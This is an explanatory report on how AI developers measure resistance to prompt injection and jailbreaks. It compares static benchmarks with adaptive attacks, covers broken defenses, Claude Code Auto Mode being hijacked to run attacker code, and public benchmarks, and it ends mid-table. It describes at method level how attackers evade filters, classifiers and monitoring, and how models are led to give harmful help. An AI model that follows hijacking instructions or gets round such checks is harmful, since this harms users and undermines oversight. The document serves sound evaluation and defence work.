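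Even scores in one table may not be comparable. The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 gives 24 Production Benchmark scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and all 24 match the April card to the third decimal place. Models answer somewhat differently each time, so OpenAI probably copied these scores instead of rerunning the models. GPT-5.5's scores changed in seven of the eight categories.

The same pattern appears in OpenAI's simulated conversations about mental health, where the difference is much larger. GPT-5.5's score fell from 98.1% in April to 82.0% in July, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 98.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.1%, so it appears to be 17 points better than GPT-5.5 but less than one point better than GPT-5.4, whose score may come from an earlier form of the test.

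### Rerunning old models

The simplest remedy is to rerun the old models whenever the test changes. OpenAI did this in April 2026, when it changed its implementation of HealthBench. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4% on the new implementation, before an adjustment for the length of its answers, which was 2.7 points better than GPT-5.4's recomputed score of 55.7%. Without the recomputed score, GPT-5.5 would have looked worse than GPT-5.4, whose score in the March card was 62.6%.

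Developers should also give a version number to every part of the test: the model and its settings, the items, the attacker, the grader and the policy. If they also save the models' responses, they can change one part at a time. For example, running a new grader on last year's responses shows how much of a change in the score comes from the grader. Versions matter even more with adaptive attackers. OpenAI tests its models against its "current strongest" automated attacker, so an improvement in GPT-Red could lower a model's score while the model stays the same. Keeping the previous GPT-Red and running both would separate the effect of a change in the attacker from the effect of a change in the model.

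When a developer replaces a test, it should report the old and new tests side by side at least once, as OpenAI did with the Standard set and the Production Benchmarks, so that readers can see how the same models score on both. The prompt injection results also overlap somewhat, because OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 models on Connectors, on Search and Function-Calling and, from August, on the GPT-Red tests.

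### A worked example with common items

Sometimes a developer can't rerun an old model, perhaps because the model has been withdrawn or the test needs hundreds of hours of human work. The developer can still compare the old results with new ones if every edition of the test includes some of the same items. Exam boards use the same method to compare pupils who sat different papers.

Suppose last year's library assistant, model A, withstood 90% of the attacks found only in the old test, and this year's assistant, model B, withstood 70% of those found only in the new test. Either the new attacks are harder or the new model is weaker. Both tests also share 200 attacks, and the table shows two possible results for model B on these.

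| | Old attacks | Common attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | Not run |
| Model B, if stronger | Not run | 90% | 70% |
| Model B, if weaker | Not run | 64% | 70% |

If model B withstood 90% of the common attacks, it is stronger than model A, and the new attacks must be harder than the old ones. The developer can also estimate what model A would have scored on them, using odds. Model A's odds of withstanding a common attack are 80 to 20, or 4, and model B's are 90 to 10, or 9, so model B's odds are 2.25 times as high. If the same ratio holds for the new attacks, then

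model A's odds on the new attacks = (70/30) / 2.25 ≈ 1.04

which is a score of about 51%. The apparent fall from 90% to 70% was really a rise from about 51% to 70%.

If model B withstood only 64% of the common attacks, the same calculation gives model A about 84% on the new attacks. The new attacks are then slightly harder than the old ones, but most of the fall in the score comes from model B being weaker than model A.

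The estimate depends on the common attacks being a fair sample of what the model can resist. If the developer has trained model B on them, model B will look stronger than it is, and the new attacks will look harder than they are. The common attacks also have to be difficult enough. Connectors couldn't be used to link GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, because both scored 100% and the ratio of their odds is undefined. The sample also has to be large enough. With 50 common attacks instead of 200, the difference between 80% and 90% would be 40 successes against 45, which could easily be luck.

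### Regression sets

A regression set is a collection of attacks that once worked. The developer reruns them on each new model to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks during its work on GPT-5.6. When somebody reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces the attack, fixes the weakness and tests again.

A saturated benchmark is still useful here, because the developer wants every model to pass and only needs to notice when one doesn't. For example, GPT-5.5 withstood 96.3% of the attacks in its first Connectors result, compared with 99.8% for GPT-5.4, so its failure rate was about 18 times as high. In its next system card, OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-5.5 without explaining whether the model or the test had changed. Scores on the filtered StrongREJECT test had also fallen in December 2025, from 97.6% for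 GPT-5.1 Instant to 87.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI traced some of the failures to the grader, but the rest appeared to be a real decline on some requests for illicit help.

Failures on a regression set are more informative than passes, because a failure shows that a known attack works on the new model, while a pass may only mean that the exact wording no longer works and an attacker could still succeed by changing a few words. Old attacks also tend to be weak against other models, as Jain and colleagues found when they replayed successful ones.

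The developer should run each attack several times. If an old jailbreak still works 10% of the time, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, while 30 runs will miss it about 4% of the time.

### Refreshing a test automatically

Writing a harder test by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, described a way to produce new jailbreak benchmarks with little human effort:

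1. Start with a list of harmful requests. The researchers took 200 from HarmBench, a public benchmark.
2. Run published attack programs against a few small "development" models, to turn the requests into a large pool of jailbreak prompts.
3. Select a few hundred prompts from the pool, favoring those that broke the most development models.
4. Freeze the selection and run it on every model under test.

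To refresh the benchmark, a developer adds newer models or attacks and repeats the process. The resource-intensive search happens only once per edition, and every model gets the same prompts, which makes models easier to compare than when an attacker writes different prompts for each one.

The researchers used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for development and tested the prompts on ten others. They measured the attacks' average success rate and how many of the 45 pairs of these ten models the benchmark could separate, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The table compares single-turn benchmarks.

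| Prompts | Average attack success rate | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's original requests | 18.4% | 34 of 45 |
| Random selection from the pool | 53.1% | 39 of 45 |
| Best prompts for each request | 73.3% | 38 of 45 |
| Prompts that broke the most development models | 81.8% | 32 of 45 |

The hardest selection of prompts separated the models least well. When most attacks succeed against most models, scores bunch near the bottom, just as they bunch near the top of a saturated test. Random selection separated one more pair of models than the best prompts for each request did, so a developer that mainly wants to compare models may not need the strongest attacks.

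Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a refreshed benchmark would rank models in the same order. They built a new edition without any of the original prompts, and it reversed the order of 4 of the 45 pairs of models. Across five changes to the process, an average of 2.4 pairs changed places. That is good consistency for a broad ranking. But models with similar scores are the most likely to change places, and a developer usually compares a new model with its immediate predecessor, which may have a similar score. The developer should therefore run both models on the new edition instead of relying on the old ranking.

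To check whether the prompts were biased against models from the same families as the development models, the researchers removed the Llama models from development and rebuilt the benchmark, then did the same with Gemma. Attack success rates for other models in the removed family changed by at most 1.6 percentage points, so the bias seems small here. Using several development models from different companies probably helped limit it.

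The method is also limited to English text and doesn't measure whether models refuse harmless requests. Because it recombines published attack programs, a developer could run the same programs to produce training data, and the refreshed test would then saturate like the old one. The researchers stress that the method does not replace red-teaming.

### Continuity or difficulty

A developer that keeps the same test for years can track a long-term trend, but the later results may all be near 100%. Replacing the test with a harder one restores useful differences between the newest models but interrupts that trend. For decisions about a new model, difficulty is more important than continuity, because a saturated test can't show whether the model is better than the one it replaces. Developers can preserve much of the trend by rerunning tests and keeping some items in common between versions, and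 a static test takes little work to rerun. Continuity is harder to preserve with human attackers, who learn from each model they attack and so can't repeat an earlier test under the same conditions.

Frequent replacement also makes it easier for a developer to hide a decline, since outsiders can't tell whether it dropped a test because scores were too high or because they were getting worse. OpenAI has mostly retired tests on which its models were doing well, which is less suspicious. But the Astra card gives no score for Astra on Connectors or on Search and Function-Calling. The last published score for a flagship model on Search and Function-Calling was GPT-5.6 Sol's 91.0%, so about one attack in eleven still succeeded. If OpenAI had published Astra's scores on both tests before retiring them, readers could have checked whether the tests were saturated.

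## Attacks that the benchmark does not contain

A model can withstand every attack in a benchmark and fail on the first one from outside it. Suppose the library's assistant has withstood all 1,000 malicious reviews in its company's test. It could still fail in three ways:

- The attacker adapts to the defense. Somebody works out how the assistant recognizes malicious reviews and writes one that it doesn't recognize.
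- A new class of attack appears. Somebody finds a trick unlike anything in the 1,000 reviews, and it works on nearly every try.
- The product gains a new surface, meaning a new place where an attacker can put material or a new action that the model can take. The company lets the assistant open files that borrowers upload, and the test contains no files.

The company can prepare for some of these better than for others. It can hire a stronger attacker to test how well its defense copes with adaptation, and it knows about new surfaces in advance because it adds them itself. But it can't test for a class of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

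### Twelve defenses against an adaptive attacker

The best evidence on adaptation comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026). The paper tested 12 published defenses, attacking each with a method chosen to suit it. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

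The 12 defenses work in four different ways:

- Prompting defenses change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting marks which parts the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request at the end, and RPO adds wording that an optimizer chose to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
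- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) classify text as safe or unsafe.
- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key after it reads the suspicious text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs.

The researchers also used four families of attack. They used gradient-based attacks on only one defense because these were so unreliable. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model had five tries per session to improve its attack, with 32 sessions for each test case, and the training program updated the model as it went. In the search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another scored them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per case. The fourth family was attacks by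 people recruited through a contest.

Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and gradient attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed every time. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, the public benchmark of agent tasks, and the search attack raised it to 96%. Data Sentinel was reported to miss almost no attacks, but the attacker evaded it every time and made the model do a different task. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense.

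For the other seven defenses, the researchers compared AgentDojo's static attack, a single template, with their search attack on 80 cases. The table shows the attack success rates for two of the four models they tested. The last column shows how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks Gemini completed with each defense in place.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
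|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of a model whose perfect score on the static test is weak evidence of robustness. The static attack never worked on it, even without a defense, so the test couldn't show whether any of the defenses helped. The search attack broke the same model in 47% to 81% of cases.

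PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Some of PIGuard's apparent robustness probably comes from blocking harmless material along with attacks.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness. That seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance in 80 independent cases, but the search varied a lot from run to run, so a second run might have narrowed the gap.

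When the attack on Data Sentinel was being trained, the attacker's early attempts all scored low. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked, and its score then rose quickly. A developer who had stopped the test before that point would have missed the weakness and recorded the defense as robust.

### The human contest

More than 500 people entered a contest that offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. They beat every challenge and produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

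The search attack and the contest had 29 scenarios in common. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the contestants, because up to 500 of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three contestants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search attack had a higher success rate than the other two.

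Nasr and colleagues list several reasons to be cautious when comparing human attackers with automated ones. Contestants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have submitted the same text repeatedly, so an average over all submissions makes people look weaker than they are. An attempt also takes far more effort for a person than for a program. The contest's results show how misleading the average can be. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, and it is more probable that different people tried the two versions, or that somebody found a good attack and kept submitting shorter versions of it, which the scoring rewarded.

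The same caution applies to the 12 defenses. The researchers tested each with roughly the procedure from its original paper, so a 96% for one and a 71% for another don't show which is better. They wanted to find out whether the original evaluations were reliable, not to rank the defenses. The results are good evidence that the evaluations were unreliable, because all 12 defenses, which were built on four different ideas, did far worse than their original figures suggested.

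The researchers also left out "plan-then-execute" defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add new ones. The attack would have been bound to fail against these defenses in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers note that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Still, their finding that every tested defense broke depends partly on which defenses they chose to test.

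### The same gap on smaller models

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two small open models. They tested seven defenses and the undefended models, first with fixed attacks and then with six kinds of adaptive attack, and recorded the highest success rate in each test. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had looked strongest against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against defenses in this group up to 50% of the time.

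These increases are smaller than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but they may still be overstated. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset", because running all 420 would have cost too much. If they picked cases in which the model was easier to attack, part of the increase would come from the selection. With 40 cases, a result of 50% is also compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 65%. The study is good evidence that defenses with low static scores can fail under adaptive attack, but it gives only a rough idea of how often they do.

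He and colleagues also explain that such different defenses fail together because each one checks whether the text looks or behaves like a known injection. An attacker can avoid a match by keeping the goal and changing the wording. Training on thousands more attacks may not help much if one attacker model wrote them all, since they may cover only a few strategies.

Their own defense has the model reason about whether each action follows from what the user asked for. In the library example, the assistant would have to explain why a question about opening hours should lead to a book reservation, however the review was worded. They also reward the attacker model for strategies that earlier attacks don't cover. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against this defense, and the average success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. These results are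 promising, and the test was harder than those many earlier defenses faced. But the same team built the defense and chose the attacks, and inventors have often been too optimistic about their own defenses.

### Three Claude models under the same attacks

The studies so far mostly concern prompt injection. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on jailbreaks. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and used an uncensored open model to write the attacks. The attacking model received only the text that each target returned.

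The static attacks disguise each request in fixed ways, such as with encodings and standard role-play templates. In the persuasion attack, the attacker model rewrites the request once, using a strategy such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback. The tree search, TAP, adapts to the target's replies. The table shows the share of attempts that at least four of five graders confirmed as successful.

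| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply (combined) | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

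A benchmark of only the fixed disguises would have given Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost perfect scores. Tree search succeeded 50 times as often as the disguises against Opus 4.8, and over 100 times as often against Fable 5. More than half of tree search's successes against each of the two Fable models came at the first of three steps.

Feedback doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Like the disguises, the persuasion attack gets no feedback, but it still succeeded 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1. These models seem to have learned to resist old disguises much better than plausible reasons for asking. A static test can therefore find weaknesses if it contains the right class of attack.

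Only the combined row compares all three models on the same requests and attacks, and the newest, Fable 5.1, did worst. That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5, because Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised every success rate, but persuasion's rate rose far more than tree search's, and tree search's rate on child-safety requests fell by almost half. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes its one attempt, so a better writer might improve persuasion most. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain, and says that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question.

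Fable 5 was the most robust model at every grading threshold, but the order of the other two depends on the threshold. Fable 5.1 came last, but Opus 4.8 would have come last if one or two graders' votes had been enough.

The mix of requests also affects the results, because the three models fail on different subjects. Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware, while both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation. Fable 5 had the highest failure rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A benchmark with twice as many hacking requests could rank the models differently even with the same attacks.

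### Refusing more often or resisting better

An attack can fail because the model returns nothing or because its reply is harmless, and the lower rows of the table separate these two cases. Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of the attempts. When it did reply to tree search, the attack succeeded 9.74% of the time, almost the same as the 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search therefore came from replying less often. If it had replied as often as Opus 4.8, with the same attack success rate among its replies, tree search would have succeeded in about 8% of attempts instead of 5%.

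On persuasion, by contrast, Fable 5 still failed far less often than the other two when only replies count, at 0.69% against 3.07% and 9.50%. It seems to have both replied less often and resisted the attacks better.

Franco concludes that refusal rate and robustness are different quantities. The distinction is useful when a developer plans to change how readily a model refuses. If Anthropic made Fable 5 less cautious after customer complaints, its tree search result could get worse even though nobody had weakened its resistance to attacks. However, the unadjusted rates are the right ones for judging the risk from the current model, because a user who wants harmful help gets no more of it from a refusal than from a safe answer.

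The adjusted rates are also imperfect because each model replied to a different set of attempts. Fable 5 may have declined the obviously harmful ones and been left with the harder cases. An empty reply may also come from a filter in front of the model, and a written refusal counts as a reply, so the figures only approximate how often each model refuses.

### A class of attack that nobody had tested

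An early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, discovered a new class of direct prompt injection that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, which had withstood every attack in OpenAI's old test of injections through function calls. The two results don't contradict each other, because the old test covered indirect injections, but a reader who knew only that test's result would have had no reason to expect the new attacks to succeed so often.

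Once OpenAI knew about the class, it could train against it. The success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%. OpenAI doesn't give a more precise figure, so the rate could still be far above the 0.05% that GPT-Red achieved across all its direct injections against the same model. The average success rate over many attacks can be very low even when one class still works fairly often.

Developers can estimate how likely they are to meet a new class, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how many species a sample has missed:

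chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new class ≈ classes seen exactly once / successful attacks so far

Suppose testers have collected 200 successful attacks on the library's assistant and sorted them into 20 classes, 6 of which contain a single attack. The chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new class is about 6/200, or 3%. If every class contained many attacks, the estimate would be close to zero.

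The method assumes that future attackers will draw on the same ideas as past ones. A new kind of attacker breaks this assumption. For example, an attacker model trained by trial and error may try attacks that people never tried. The estimate is therefore better for judging whether the current testers have run out of ideas than for predicting what someone else will find.

### Auto Mode and a 0.00% score

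The number of combinations an attacker can try grows quickly as a system gains inputs and actions. If the library's assistant reads three kinds of material and can take four actions, there are 12 combinations. If the company adds one more of each, there are 20. The old benchmark covers at most 12 of these, and its score does not change when the new eight are added.

Coding agents have far more combinations than this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read web pages, change files and run commands on the user's computer. It used to ask for approval before each risky step, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and gradually stopped paying close attention. In Auto Mode, a classifier checks the actions instead of the user. Anthropic made Auto Mode the default on several plans in August 2026.

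To support the decision, Anthropic commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in Auto Mode, and the results for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were the same. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.83% of the time in a similar mode of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying a few weeks earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack."

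On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported an attack on the same model in the same mode in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. A user asked for a summary of a website, and the attacker's code ended up running on the user's computer. The attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three of five runs for the main version and three of five and four of five for two others.

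That makes 10 successes in 15 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Rehberger calls the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. But even if the true rate were 40%, chance would not explain the difference from Anthropic's result. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as a single trial, zero successful attacks suggests a rate below about 4% for similar attacks.

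Rehberger designed his attack for the system he was attacking, whereas Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so its test of Opus 5 was static. Rehberger's attack may not even count as prompt injection. Willison first described it that way, then agreed with a reader that the model never obeyed a malicious instruction from the website. The harm came from the environment the agent was working in. A benchmark of planted instructions wouldn't contain such an attack, however many scenarios it had.

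The two figures also measure different things, since the 0.00% is an average over many scenarios and the 60% to 80% is the success rate of one finished attack. If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario, the overall success rate would have risen to only about 0.9%. Most readers would still have called that excellent, although an attacker who knew the method could have succeeded most of the time.

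Another figure in Anthropic's article suggests that the test provided little evidence about Auto Mode. Without Auto Mode or any other safeguard, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, which left hardly any failures for the classifier to prevent.

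Anthropic's other tests were more informative. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic improved it. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Auto Mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers caught only 13.6%. Rehberger's result is consistent with this comparison, because a user who approves nearly everything might well have approved each step of the attack.

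Anthropic told Rehberger that Auto Mode was working as designed. Rehberger paraphrased the company as calling it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic had also warned in its article that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This description of the product is fair, but it implies considerably less protection than a chart showing 0.00%.

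### Do these attackers have realistic access?

Developers can object, with some justification, that adaptive attacks succeed only because researchers give the attacker more access or time than a real one would have. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, for example, the search attack received each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker would rarely see.

Knowing about the MELON defense helped the search attack, but the attack didn't depend on it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defense and 95% of the time when it knew exactly how the defense worked. It also didn't need a huge number of queries. In the cases where an attack succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defense.

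In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) made models' answers more harmful with programs designed to improve prompts for ordinary tasks. A GPT-5.1 grader scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous). The average score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for the open model Qwen3 8B and from 0.046 to 0.347 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The programs did this by rewriting the system prompt, which a customer building a product on the model can change but someone using a finished chatbot normally can't. So the result is relevant to companies that sell access to a model, but much less so to the library, whose visitors can't edit the assistant's instructions. The programs also optimized for the same grader that produced the final scores, and the researchers checked only 25 answers by hand.

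The objection that monitoring would stop an attacker who needs many attempts is weak for publicly available agents. An attacker can buy a subscription, practice on a private copy until an attack works, and then plant it where a stranger's agent will find it. The developer might see hundreds of failures from one customer's account, but the victim encounters only the version that works. The objection is stronger for jailbreaks that require many suspicious conversations with a closely monitored system, because the developer can suspend the account before the attacker succeeds. A developer that relies on monitoring should say how many attempts it allows and test with at least that many.

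### Would another layer stop the attack?

A second objection is that real products have more than one defense. Franco did not model production filters or monitoring and accepts that they would reduce attack success rates. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defenses one at a time.

Adding more defenses of the same kind doesn't seem to help enough. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got through combinations of filters, though they consider filters "useful" against unsophisticated attackers. Rehberger's attack got past all three layers of defense in Auto Mode, which were Anthropic's training of the model to resist injections, a probe that scanned incoming material, and a classifier that checked the agent's actions.

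One layer can interfere with another. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Auto Mode's classifier allowed a malicious program to start, and when Claude detected a problem and tried to stop the program, the classifier blocked the command.

Layers that don't have to recognize an attack offer better protection. If an agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the user's passwords or free access to the internet, a successful attack can do much less damage, even if nobody has seen that kind of attack before. Rehberger and Willison recommend sandboxes for coding agents. Anthropic says it built Auto Mode partly because a sandbox has to be configured for each new capability and removes access that many useful tasks need. The equivalent for the library's assistant would be to make borrowers confirm each reservation with a button. This would work however clever the malicious review was, but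 only if borrowers read what they were confirming.

### What static tests can still catch

The last reply is that developers use static tests to notice when a new version of a model gets worse, not to prove that the model is secure. Adaptive attackers are less suited to this because they behave differently each time. The evidence supports this reply, but only for the kinds of attack that the static test contains.

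In Franco's study, the fixed disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, so a regression test built only from them could easily have missed a growing weakness to persuasion. But the persuasive rewrites could also have been used as a static test. If Franco had saved all 7,826 rewrites written for Fable 5 and sent the same text to Fable 5.1, a rise from 0.42% to several percent would have been clear evidence of a regression, because the change of attacker model could not have explained it.

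## How internal results compare with public and third-party tests

A developer can run the same saved attacks against two of its own models and see which resists them better. Comparing its models with a competitor's requires running the same test on both. Public benchmarks make this possible, and several outside organizations now run private tests on models from many developers.

### What public benchmarks contribute

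Researchers used to test jailbreaks on requests they had picked themselves and grade the replies by their own rules, so success rates from two papers could differ for reasons unrelated to the attacks. In 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues built HarmBench to standardize these choices. It has 510 harmful behaviors, a fixed reply length and a trained classifier as the grader. They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses, and found that no attack or defense worked in every case. They also found that changing only the reply length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%, so using the same length makes results comparable even if that length isn't the best one.

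JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, followed a few weeks later. It pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same subjects, and has a public archive of the exact prompts that jailbroke each model. Other teams can use the archive to check a claimed attack without rebuilding the attack themselves. The first models on its leaderboard included Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete.

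HarmBench is now more useful as a source of requests for building new tests than as a test itself. Zhang and colleagues built harder prompts from its requests, and its grader did badly on the ambiguous replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

AgentDojo has lasted better because it combines simulated workplaces with a list of attacks, so anyone can add new attacks and keep the rest of the test the same. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published it in 2024 with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or sorting emails, and 629 cases in which an attacker plants an instruction to divert the agent. A program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

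AgentDojo's original attacks provide little information about recent models such as GPT-5 Mini, which resisted the static template but usually failed against a search attack. US government testers at CAISI had found a similar gap earlier. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, new attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%.

Outsiders can also reanalyze the results of public benchmarks, which they can't do when a system card gives only a single percentage. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page lists results for 29 agents on 1,081 items, with about a quarter of the agent-item combinations missing. A reader can look up which items a particular agent failed, or drop the items that every agent passed.

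### AILuminate's gap between ordinary and attacked performance

MLCommons, an industry consortium, already had a general safety benchmark called AILuminate when it added a jailbreak test. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5. The tester first sends a model 1,200 plainly worded harmful requests, then sends each request again in several disguises, one for each attack tactic. The main result is the difference:

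resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies to disguised requests

The average for 39 open models fell from 79.89% on plain requests to 60.07% under attack. Every model did worse under attack, and 35 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

A gap can be small because the models already handle plain requests poorly. The gap was smallest for sexual content, at 6.4 points, but the models gave safe replies to only 59.28% of the plain requests in that category, which left fewer safe replies for the attacks to turn unsafe. A developer could even shrink its gap by making its model less safe on plain requests, so the gap is only useful alongside the two scores used to calculate it.

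Grading errors also make the size of the gap uncertain. In a check on 921 items with known answers, the grader passed 17.1% of the unsafe replies and failed 29.7% of the safe ones. At those error rates, a model that gave only safe replies would score about 70%. The average score on plain requests was higher than that, so the grader must have made fewer mistakes on those replies. If the published error rates apply to replies under attack, the true share of safe replies there was about 81%, and grading errors could explain the entire gap. Those rates probably overstate the grader's mistakes, because the 921 items may have been unusually hard to judge. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the grader isn't accurate enough for a full release, but consider its signal stable enough to assign broad grades.

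The results in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* don't name the models, so a buyer can't use them to choose between products. MLCommons planned version 1.0 for early 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a method for sorting single-message attacks into non-overlapping categories by how they work, and stressed that this was "not a Benchmark release". It also recommends checking the grader separately on each kind of attack, since an average can hide blind spots.

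### How public items become training data

Copies of a public benchmark can end up in the web text that developers use for training. This probably does less damage with a list of harmful requests than with an exam, because the right response is usually to refuse, so there are no answers to learn.

Deliberate training on public jailbreaks matters more. A developer that wants its model to refuse dangerous requests has good reason to collect known jailbreaks and train on them, and a public archive is the easiest place to find them. This makes the model somewhat safer, but the archive is no longer a fair test of that model.

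Suppose a model withstands 98% of the attacks it trained on and 80% of new ones. If four fifths of a public benchmark was in its training data, it will score about 94%. A tester who has only the public items can't tell this model from one that withstands 94% of all attacks.

A second, unpublished set of test items would reveal any difference between a model's performance on familiar and new items. SecureBio keeps such a set for its own evaluations and regularly compares models' scores on the two sets. It also adds canary strings, unusual pieces of text that make leaked copies easy to find. AILuminate has a practice set for developers and a hidden official set, but the jailbreak prompts in version 0.5 came from the practice set.

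### Gray Swan's private tests

Gray Swan keeps the items in its Frontier Hazard Tracker private to keep them out of training data. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a jailbreak gets help with chemical or biological weapons in a single attempt, and cover 54 models each. These are the results for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
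|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
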